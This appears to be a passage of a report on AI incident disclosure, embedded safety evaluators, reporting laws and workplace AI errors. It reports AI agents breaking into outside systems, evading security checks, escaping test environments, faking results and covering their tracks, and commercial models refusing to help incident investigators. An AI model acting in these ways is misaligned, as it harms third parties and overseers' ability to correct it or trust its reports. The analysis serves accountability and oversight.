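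| What evaluators may say about limits | Whether the company made redactions, and whether findings depended on them | Which access they requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected their conclusions | What they could not assess, and how redactions affect their conclusions |

The right to disclose limits on their work gives evaluators some protection against misleading readers by omission. If a company removes the evidence for an alarming conclusion, evaluators can at least report that evidence is missing, though this may not help readers judge the conclusion.

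METR's first report under the new arrangement with Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Another expert might have interpreted much of that evidence differently. METR published a table of which evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement about what it means.

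Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. This is a serious restriction, because the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in was never meant for release either. If Transluce found similar behaviour in such a model, it could tell OpenAI but not the public. This is partly offset because, under the terms, the Safety and Security Committee receives the complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can also approach the committee directly if a dispute with OpenAI's managers continues.

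Apollo can't publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo's announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule prevents an employee's guess from appearing as fact. But an employee who criticizes a project in confidence may worry that Apollo will take the remark to OpenAI for confirmation. After the October dismissals, employees may be especially careful about what they tell outsiders.

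OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce employees who take part and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. This vetting is reasonable for people who will see sensitive systems, but a company could use it to keep out a known critic.

The agreements don't prevent evaluators from publicly criticizing their hosts while they work. In early December, with most of the pilot still to come, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the complaint a mischaracterization.

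Sam Altman promised in September to provide access comparable to an employee's, but Transluce states that its access is not comparable. Mowshowitz thinks the pilots may satisfy the White House accord but not Altman's promise. Transluce and OpenAI plan to arrange broader access in early 2027.

The companies have good reasons for some limits. Anthropic says that information about its safety work could help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets, such as how it trains its models. It told METR that the redactions in the November report were meant to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. Withholding that information protects Anthropic's business, but people who want AI development to slow down may also support it. Still, outsiders can't check whether a particular redaction serves its stated purpose.

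Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in development decisions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least quarterly, and clear ways to escalate concerns. The OpenAI pilots are temporary, so they do not yet meet the recommendation for continuous assessments.

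### The wish to be invited back

An evaluator who takes no money still wants access to the next model. Let v be the value that the evaluator places on publishing a harsh finding in full, F the value of future access, and r the extra risk of losing that access by publishing. Publishing in full is the better choice if

v > r × F

If publishing a frank report is worth 2 to an evaluator and keeping future access is worth 10, the evaluator should publish only when the chance of losing access by doing so is below 20%. The evaluator may value access for unselfish reasons, since it could let them discover something more dangerous later. So even a conscientious evaluator who refuses payment can have a strong reason to soften a report.

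Other industries provide better evidence of how dependence affects evaluators. In a study published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran an experiment with auditors who measured pollution at factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others repeat some measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy.

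Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. The new rules combined random assignment, checks and changes to pay. Auditors working under them were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories went on to reduce their pollution. Because the researchers introduced the three changes together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

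Evidence from credit ratings supports the same conclusion. Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, while its rival Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie reported in 2012 that Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's during those years, then raised them to about the same level once it also charged issuers.

Those auditors and agencies depended on their clients for income, so the results may overstate the danger for a nonprofit such as METR, which is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the approach down, but a company that might one day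 sell itself to the organization it assesses has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with it.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke its access at will. The essay also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. These ties could make evaluators less frank even if their access were guaranteed, because people are reluctant to embarrass their friends.

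METR's record includes some evidence that an evaluator can criticize a company publicly without losing access. In May 2026 METR (2026) publicly concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Its criticisms included the size and framing of a staff survey that the report relied on. Five months later Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. One case can't show that criticism is always safe, and Anthropic may have wanted an evaluator with a reputation for independence.

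Companies can also influence which findings appear by deciding whether to take part. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company approved the non-public information METR could disclose, and could leave the exercise without METR announcing it. The option to leave unannounced may have persuaded cautious companies to join, but because of it, readers can't know whether a company with worse results dropped out.

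The Gujarat experiment suggests that evaluators would speak more frankly if a regulator or an industry body chose them, paid them from a common fund, and had a different team repeat some of the work. The company could then no longer reward a lenient report by inviting the evaluator back. No AI company has agreed to this, and there may be too few qualified evaluators to assign them at random. Multi-year agreements with evaluators would be a smaller step in the same direction.

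### Legal protection for outside researchers

Researchers who test a product without the company's permission risk losing their accounts or being sued. To find out whether a chatbot will help with a crime, a researcher has to ask it to, and the company's terms of use often forbid such requests. Companies have a reason to forbid them, since a researcher and a criminal may type the same words.

In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor" in which companies would promise not to sue or suspend the accounts of researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Disputed suspensions would get an independent review. In a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and another group of researchers also proposed standard reports of AI flaws and a way to send them to every developer whose models might share the flaw. One company's bug report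 rarely reaches its competitors. Sharing reports this way would address that problem, which the Aviation Safety Reporting System solved for pilots.

American law only partly protects outside evaluators. Since 2022 the Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to charge people with computer crimes for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop a company from suing, and because it was written for research into security flaws, it may not cover someone who tests whether a model is biased or flatters its users. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption from one part of copyright law for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in AI models.

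HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, published a safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Companies can choose whether to adopt it, and those that do agree to treat good-faith testing as authorized, take no legal action over it, and waive terms of use that conflict with it.

Outside evaluators working inside a company have permission to test, but they may lack the whistleblower protection its employees have. METR's staff at Anthropic do the kind of work that California's SB 53 covers, but METR employs them, so it is doubtful that the act would protect them if they took a redacted finding to the authorities. The Senate amendment that extends protection to contractors might not help either, if it does not count people without a paid contract as contractors.

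## What companies disclose to the public and to regulators

Google learned in July 2026 that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during a hacking test in May. Google confirmed this publicly on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal contacted it. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*, Google said it had not announced the break-ins sooner because the model had done the companies no harm and had ended each intrusion once it determined that the target was real.

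Employees, testers and evaluators can bring a failure to executives' attention, but executives usually decide whether outsiders hear about it too.

### What a company gains and loses by disclosing

A company that discloses a failure publicly lets others check whether they have the same problem. The company may earn some trust, and it can describe the event before a journalist does. It also risks lawsuits, investigations and bad press, and the details may help competitors or hackers.

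Like the engineer who found a badly configured test, a company faces certain harm if it admits a failure and only possible harm if it stays silent. But other organizations get most of the benefit of a company's disclosure, so a company that considers only its own interests will disclose too little.

Studies in other industries disagree about whether openness benefits the organization. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims per patient then fell by 36% and lawsuits per patient by 65%. The study had no comparison group, and claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan. A 2018 study of Massachusetts hospitals, also led by Kachalia, included a comparison group and found that some of the hospitals that adopted a similar programme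 saw improvements in claims or legal costs, and none did worse.

These hospitals told the patients concerned privately and offered them money, so public disclosure may work differently. Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne (2018) studied cyberattacks on American companies and found that share prices fell by about 0.7% when companies disclosed an attack themselves, but by about 3.6% when they withheld it and others later revealed it. Some of this gap could exist because companies hide their worst attacks. Yubo Chen, Shankar Ganesan and Yong Liu (2009) found the opposite for consumer product recalls, where share prices fell more when companies acted early than when they waited. Investors may have taken a quick recall as a sign that the product was especially dangerous.

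Disclosure can benefit the public even when it doesn't benefit the company. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti (2011) estimated that American laws requiring companies to tell people about data breaches reduced identity theft by about 6%. No comparable study of AI companies seems to exist.

### Who spoke first in 2026

Hugging Face was the first to announce that its servers had been broken into. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the intrusion and that the company did not know which model the system used. The company had informed law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens. It also warned other companies under attack that commercial AI models had refused to help analyse the intrusion, because their safeguards did not distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging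 Face had instead used a model that it could run on its own computers.

OpenAI identified itself as the source on 21 July, a day after making the connection. The disclosure was in a sense voluntary, since nobody had publicly accused the company. But Hugging Face had already found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, according to OpenAI's technical report, and would probably have identified the company soon.

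In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity internally. It did not mention the warnings its staff had received in May and June, perhaps because the company had not yet connected them. Within days, people in the industry were asking for more information. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, quotes Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, who wanted enough detail for others to learn from the case "rather than blowing past it". John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, asked for a transcript.

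On 28 July OpenAI added seven bullet points, disclosing that its agents had also used accounts on four other services, which it did not name. A source told Reuters that one was the cloud company Modal (Quartz, 2026). Modal said that the agents had entered through a page a customer had left unprotected, and that its own platform was intact. Hugging Face published a much longer account at about the same time. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) shows that each company supplied facts the other had left out. Hugging Face gave the dates of the attack, and OpenAI named the software its agents had exploited to get online.

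OpenAI wrote in one bullet point that no models "planned for upcoming release" were involved in exploiting Hugging Face. The statement was accurate but could mislead readers, because it did not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part but had already been released. Forlini's article incorrectly reported that none of the models involved had been intended for public release.

The public did not learn of the earlier warnings until the 26 August report, 36 days after the first statement. By then other organizations had described their own failures, and more followed in the autumn. The table covers the main cases in which AI agents affected outsiders.

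| Made public in 2026 | What had happened | First to speak publicly |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 30 July | Claude models broke into three organizations | Anthropic |
| 4 August | Agents in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) targeted real people and organizations | AISI |
| Early August | An OpenAI model attacked a real website during a test run by Irregular, an outside testing company | OpenAI |
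| 5 August | Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company | The Information, a news site |
| September | OpenAI's agents exchanged thousands of messages on public wikis | Outside researchers |
| September | OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software | Outside researchers |
| 18 September | Gemini broke into three companies | The Wall Street Journal |
| Late September | An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal | The Australian government |
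| October | OpenAI's agents edited Wikimedia sites and tried to exploit a note-taking tool there | The Wikimedia Foundation |
| 9 October | Anthropic's agents filled in forms on outside websites | Anthropic |

Outsiders revealed the failure first in seven of the 11 cases. The table leaves out failures that no one has revealed, so a company's chance of being found out can't be taken to be 64%.

In the last case, Anthropic's announcement left out the names of the websites. The New York Times, citing two sources, reported that the agents had submitted 20 visa applications to the US State Department. All were incomplete, and the department did not process them.

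In the Australian case, OpenAI told the affected agency privately before anyone told the public. The agent entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, on 18 June. OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency that runs it, on 10 September, 84 days later (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026). The agent had opened both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026), but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026). In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to members of the Australian parliament (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

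The 84 days include any time before OpenAI knew about the intrusion, so they do not measure how long the company withheld the news. Reports can also stall after they leave a company, as well as inside it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses officials' emails and text messages to describe the government's delays.

### Whether one disclosure led to others

OpenAI's statement prompted Anthropic's. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's statement, which it cited as the reason for the search. It identified three break-ins by the next day, notified the affected organizations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organizations it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. Without OpenAI's disclosure, they and Anthropic might not have found out about them.

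Anthropic's search probably helped Meta and Google learn of their own cases. On 27 July Anthropic also notified Irregular, which had run the tests. An Irregular spokesperson said that the company had notified all the relevant AI developers in late July, and that the same security problems lay behind the Gemini break-ins (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). The dates suggest, but don't prove, that Irregular looked for other cases because Anthropic had contacted it.

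Companies learned of the failures before they were willing to publish them. Anthropic had publicly encouraged other developers to review their tests, but Meta confirmed its case only after The Information got the story from unnamed sources (Mann, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*), and Google waited about seven weeks. By September, three of Google's competitors had admitted similar failures, which would have made another admission less shocking, but this did not persuade Google to speak.

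Sharing information earlier could have prevented some of the break-ins. Anthropic's first case happened in April and Google's in May, both in tests run by Irregular. If someone had spotted the open internet connection in April and warned Irregular's other clients, Google's model might never have got online. The crew of TWA Flight 514 died because a warning stayed within one airline. In the AI cases, nobody had noticed the problem in time, so companies would have needed better monitoring as well as a way to share warnings.

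### The investigations that followed

Soon after OpenAI's admission, fifteen states asked it to preserve documents, and Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena in the week of the company's August report, according to Axios. Meta heard from a US senator within two days. In a 7 August letter to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned the company's safeguards, its ability to detect unusual behaviour, and how it authorizes tests with weaker restrictions.

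Google had also known about its break-ins since July, but lawmakers could not ask about them for another six weeks. Executives at other companies may conclude that silence at least delays questions. The officials had good reasons to ask theirs, and some inquiries would probably have come anyway because Hugging Face had reported a crime. But companies have little reason to come forward if officials are no gentler with those that do than with those that journalists expose.

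Some companies have become more open despite this pressure. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six cases in which its models had hidden mistakes or made up data, and set out how it would report such incidents in future (Constantin, 2026, *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*). It was also introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Publishing smaller failures regularly could make each one less of a scandal and lead employees to think that small failures are worth mentioning.

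### How companies explain the cause

Employees can infer from a company's public explanation of a failure how it treats people who make mistakes. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, attributed the instructions to an employee who had come from OpenAI and who, he said, "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet".

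Three months later, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the chatbot's instructions, made at about 3:15 a.m. by someone who bypassed the company's review process. It did not name the person. xAI promised to publish the instructions, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

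If xAI's account is right, the change in May was a violation rather than an error, and even a just culture would allow punishment. But one person had been able to change what a chatbot told millions of people, and something similar had happened in February. Explaining the incident only by the employee's actions would have overlooked this weakness. xAI's description of the cause was worse than its remedies, which did address the weakness.

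Anthropic explained a different kind of failure in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025. Users had complained for weeks that Claude's answers were getting worse. The company traced this to three overlapping faults in its infrastructure:

- It sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first, but 16% in the worst hour.
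- A wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.
- A fault in the software that prepares models to run on certain chips sometimes made Claude choose the wrong words.

In its postmortem, Anthropic blamed no employee. It admitted that its tests had missed the problems with Claude and that it had not connected a rise in complaints with a routine change it had made the same day. An engineer who reads this has less reason to fear reporting a faulty setting. The postmortem also served Anthropic's interests by letting it deny that it had deliberately made Claude worse to cope with high demand.

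The two companies' statements are hard to use as a comparison of their cultures, because a server fault is less embarrassing than a chatbot that repeats political propaganda and easier to explain without blaming anyone. xAI also gave a more technical account in July 2025, after Grok had praised Hitler. It said that a change to the code around the model had been active for 16 hours, and it quoted the instructions responsible. Nobody has measured how any of these statements affected what employees later reported.

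After the break-ins of 2026, several companies had to explain similar failures at the same contractor, Irregular. Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had inadvertently given its model internet access, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards. If so, Meta's explanation was incomplete. A company that accepts it may replace its contractor without changing how it checks tests.

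A company's first explanation of an incident may need correcting, and a company that says early on that its explanation is provisional can correct it later without seeming to have hidden something. OpenAI at first treated the Hugging Face break-in mainly as a security problem. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page that OpenAI has kept updating, now attributes the break-in to models that used misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers did not intend, to solve hard tasks. In its first account of its own incidents, Anthropic treated them as closer to operational failures, but it described this as its current understanding and promised updates if any details changed. A month later, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its analysis was still under way.

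### What the law requires companies to report

California, New York (through its RAISE Act) and the European Union require developers of the most advanced models to report some failures.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| What counts | Death or injury from a stolen or altered model or from loss of control; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | The same as in California | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights |
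| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
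| Models used only internally | Covered | Covered | Doubtful |

A voluntary code of practice makes the European deadline more precise. Companies that follow it send a first report within two days if a model has disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

The Hugging Face break-in shows how much these laws leave out. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the European duties apply once a company has placed a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the model that did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on the market, also took part, so OpenAI might have had to report that model's smaller role if the harm was serious enough.

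California's law covers internal models, and its reporting form must include a question about whether an incident involved one. But nobody was hurt, and the damage was presumably far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe, so the remaining category is deception. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies. OpenAI's test was designed to make models hack an assigned target, not to make them deceive OpenAI, so the exception for tests may not apply. The state would still have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" about losing control of AI, which supports that claim, but a lawyer could argue either side.

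If the incident counted, OpenAI had until about 4 August to report it. Outsiders can't easily check whether it did so, because California exempts these reports from its public records law. The exemption protects trade secrets and security details and makes honest reporting less risky for companies, but the public has to trust the state to notice when a company fails to report.

Published commitments are easier for outsiders to check. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own safety framework required (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous. The group could make its case only because OpenAI had published both the framework and a safety report on the model.

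None of these reporting duties requires a developer to tell the organization whose systems its model entered. Other laws may, for instance when personal data is involved. The victim needs the information sooner than a regulator does, because it may need to replace stolen passwords.

### How many incidents there are

No government has yet published how many reports it has received under these laws. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary every year from January 2027. A low number of reports in the first summary would be hard to interpret, because the legal definition excludes so much.

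The best-known count is in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Examples include escaping a test environment, faking results and covering their tracks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part and gave METR non-public information.

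The 44 incidents show that such behaviour occurs at more than one company. They don't show how common it is, because participation was voluntary and companies could report only the incidents they had noticed. Calculating a rate would also require the number of tasks the agents had attempted. The rate would be about one in 227 if they had attempted 10,000 tasks, but about one in 23,000 if they had attempted a million.

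The report covers February and March 2026, before the break-ins at Irregular's tests and at Hugging Face. It therefore does not show whether companies would have voluntarily disclosed incidents that harmed outsiders, which are more embarrassing.

### Proposals for better reporting

A company has little reason to warn its competitors on its own, but all of them could gain from a rule that makes everyone do so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers use the same contractor and one of them discovers a fault in its tests. Announcing the fault costs that developer 5 and saves each of the others 2. The total saving is 8, so the announcement is worthwhile overall, but the developer that makes it only loses. If each developer is equally likely to be the one that finds the next fault, a rule requiring disclosure is worth

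(1/5) × (−5) + (4/5) × 2 = 0.6

to each of them on average. If they could report confidentially, at a cost of 1 instead of 5, the rule would be worth 1.4.

A neutral body could collect confidential reports from companies, remove details that identify the company where possible, and warn others, as NASA does for pilots. Google's case would have suited such a system. The break-ins did little harm, but the open connection and the overlap between fictional and real company names were worth knowing about. Companies could use confidentiality to hide failures from the public, so the system should handle near misses and minor incidents, and should not replace telling victims or announcing serious harm.

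**Protection from liability** would further reduce the cost of reporting, but it could be unfair to victims. If OpenAI could avoid all claims by reporting promptly, Hugging Face would have to pay for the repairs itself. A narrower rule would keep the report out of lawsuits but still let victims sue over the event. American law has treated hospitals' safety reports this way since 2005. Patients who sue generally can't obtain a report the hospital sent to a patient safety organization, but they can still use their medical records. Similarly, courts could have access to an AI company's logs while its candid analysis of what went wrong stayed protected.

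**Mandatory reporting** covers companies that would never report voluntarily, but the American hospitals' failures show that a legal duty does not guarantee reports. Regulators would need to check companies' records, as the hospital inspectors did, and penalties would need to be large enough to matter to companies of this size. A $1 million fine is probably too small. The definition of a reportable incident also matters, because one limited to deaths or catastrophic damage would have excluded most of the cases in the table.

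Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to go further and make companies publish records of what their engineers asked the agents to do and what the agents did. This would let outsiders check a company's explanation. But the records may contain working attack methods and victims' private data. Anthropic said it initially released only one redacted transcript to protect the affected organizations. Giving the full records to investigators instead of the public would avoid most of this danger.

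METR proposes that companies log incidents systematically and that outside researchers lead or closely review root-cause investigations of the most serious ones. The researchers would establish what the model did, what safeguards were in place, whether the model tried to deceive people, and whether its training had encouraged the behaviour. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, search the training data and interview staff. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so it suggests narrower early investigations that could make the basic facts public sooner.

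METR's investigation at OpenAI had far less access than this, and the company and METR had to agree on its scope. METR also has an interest in the proposal, since it is one of the few organizations able to do the work. Its main questions are about the model's motives, although people decided to let the test continue on 27 June. An investigation that left out those people's decisions could explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face but not why nobody stopped them.

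The US National Transportation Safety Board is one model for covering both. It investigates aviation accidents without assigning legal blame, and federal law bars lawyers from using its reports as evidence in suits for damages, though they can still use the underlying facts. An AI investigator with similar powers could ask an on-call engineer why it had seemed unnecessary to stop the test. If the employer could not use the answer to justify a dismissal, the engineer would have more reason to be frank than in an interview with the employer's lawyers.

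## How organizations that use AI treat its mistakes

Most people who see an AI system fail at work did not build it and cannot repair it. A clerk who handles an AI tool's summaries, or a doctor who reads a scan alongside the tool's suggestion, usually has instructions to check the output before relying on it. This is sensible, but it makes the employee answerable for the tool's mistakes. The employee is also at fault for overriding the tool when it was right.

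In 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked people to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient when an AI tool had spotted the bleed, compared with 50% when the tool had missed it too, although the radiologist made the same mistake in both versions.

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects a company's records. A clerk checks 1,000 AI-written summaries a week. The tool gets 1% of them wrong and the clerk catches 80% of those, so two errors a week reach customers. The developer then releases an update that doubles the tool's error rate. Now four errors a week reach customers, although the clerk is as careful as before.

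If the company records each of these errors as the clerk's failure to check, it will think the clerk is getting worse rather than the tool. The errors the clerk caught rose from eight a week to 16 and would have revealed the problem sooner, but they probably left no record. Sidhu and colleagues note that, unlike older high-risk industries, AI has no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses.

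### The moral crumple zone

The term "moral crumple zone", which came up in connection with Uber's safety driver, comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that an operator who absorbs the blame for an automated system protects the technology instead. This can happen by accident or by design.

One of Elish's main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. In early headlines, the press blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the operators had to infer its level from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks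 about the clogged pipe that started the accident but chose not to shut down the reactor.

Elish objects to treating the operators' actions as the whole explanation, though she does not claim that they did nothing wrong. Such an explanation leaves out the people who designed the control room and ran the plant. A manager who wants to avoid that mistake can ask whether the employee had enough time, information and authority to prevent the failure. A clerk with 20 seconds for each summary did not have enough time, regardless of the instructions.

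Elish chose famous accidents, so her cases can't show how often operators take the blame. Operators don't always take it. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) report in *From Incidents to Insights* that some journalists blamed Tesla instead of the driver when Teslas in Autopilot mode hit parked emergency vehicles.

### Who answers for failures in the public record

Richards, Benn and Zilka studied how organizations respond to AI failures, using all 962 incidents and 4,743 linked reports in the AI Incident Database as of 10 March 2025. They sorted the incidents by whether the developer and deployer were known and whether they were the same organization. Two of the researchers also labelled who was harmed and checked each other's labels. They then read the 638 reports on the 48 incidents for which the database's editors had tagged at least one response.

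| Developer and deployer | Share of all incidents | Share of incidents with a tagged response |
|---|---|---|
| Known, and the same organization | 45% | 33% |
| Neither known | 9.4% | 29% |

These percentages imply that about 4% of incidents in the first group had a tagged response, compared with about 15% in the second. The second group's rate is higher, even though it had nobody to answer for the failures, because most of the tagged responses did not come from a responsible company. About 80% of the incidents in that group involved deepfakes, and the responses came from victims, parents, schools and lawmakers.

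Only five of the 163 tagged reports were official responses from a developer or deployer. (One passage in the paper gives the total as 64.) Even in these, the organizations said they intended to learn but didn't say what they had learned. When companies responded indirectly, for example through a spokesperson's answer to a journalist, they often blamed someone else. The publisher of *Sports Illustrated*, accused of running AI-generated articles under invented authors' names, blamed the company that had supplied the articles. After a tool for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, the developer's spokesperson said customers could tailor it to their own practice.

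Richards and colleagues found no responses from large technology companies when another business had deployed their language models. A developer can leave such cases to its customer, who may not understand the model well enough to explain what went wrong.

The figures are rough because the database relies on news stories, mostly in English, and its editors began tagging responses only in 2023, so it may be missing some companies' explanations. The study also covers only public statements, and organizations may have treated their own employees better or worse than those statements suggest.

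### Hidden use and hidden mistakes

An employer can't record a mistake as an AI failure if it doesn't know the employee used AI. The University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, as TechInformed reports. According to OODA Loop's *Why Employees Aren’t Transparent About Their AI Usage*, 57% of the employees surveyed admitted hiding their use of AI at work. Two thirds had relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and more than half said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

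If both questions went to the same employees, at least 7% had both hidden their AI use and made mistakes because of AI, since 57% and 50% add up to 107%. The overlap could be as high as 50%. The published figures don't show how many people told a manager about their mistakes, which is what an employer would most need to know.

Other surveys give very different numbers. Almost one in ten British workers told Deloitte they had used an AI tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of (Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026)). But *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a survey in which two thirds of office workers admitted secretly using banned tools. Different samples and wording probably explain part of the gap. Neither figure is comparable with KPMG's, because people can also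 hide their use of a tool their employer allows.

Employees have several reasons to hide AI use. Nicole Gillespie, who led the Melbourne study, told HR Grapevine (2025) that people hide their use of generative AI if their employer prohibits it, and that they feel pressure to use it to keep up. *Workers feel using AI is 'cheating', hide AI use from employers* (McNamara, 2026) reports an Employment Hero survey of Australian workers in which more than 40% agreed that using AI feels like "cheating". Cawley (2026), in *Younger workers are hiding AI usage from bosses*, connects the secrecy with fear of losing one's job. Lifting a ban would not remove that fear or the embarrassment about using AI.

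An employee who reports a mistake made by a banned AI tool also has to admit to using the tool. Just culture protects people who admit errors but not necessarily those who break rules, so the sensible choice for a frightened employee is to correct the work and say nothing. An employer could promise not to punish employees for using an unapproved tool if they promptly report its mistakes. This would weaken the ban a little, and the employer would still have to act if an employee had uploaded customers' data. But a ban that employees secretly ignore protects the data no better, and it also discourages them from reporting mistakes.

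### What hospitals record

Hospitals have more practice than most employers at collecting error reports, but no study appears to have compared the AI errors that clinicians notice with those they report. The closest evidence comes from medical device reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), most of which come from manufacturers rather than clinicians.

In 2024, Jessica Handley and colleagues reviewed 429 of these reports on devices that use AI. They judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in 25% of cases. In another 35%, the report contained too little information to tell. For example, a hospital that reads only "the scan was misinterpreted" can't know whether the software or the doctor misread it.

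In 2023, David Lyell and colleagues studied 266 such events and attributed 93% of them to the device and 7% to the way people used it. The events involving use were about four times as likely as the others to have harmed someone. People's mistakes with AI tools may be particularly dangerous, or staff may seldom report their own mistakes unless a patient gets hurt. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

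### Amazon and "user error"

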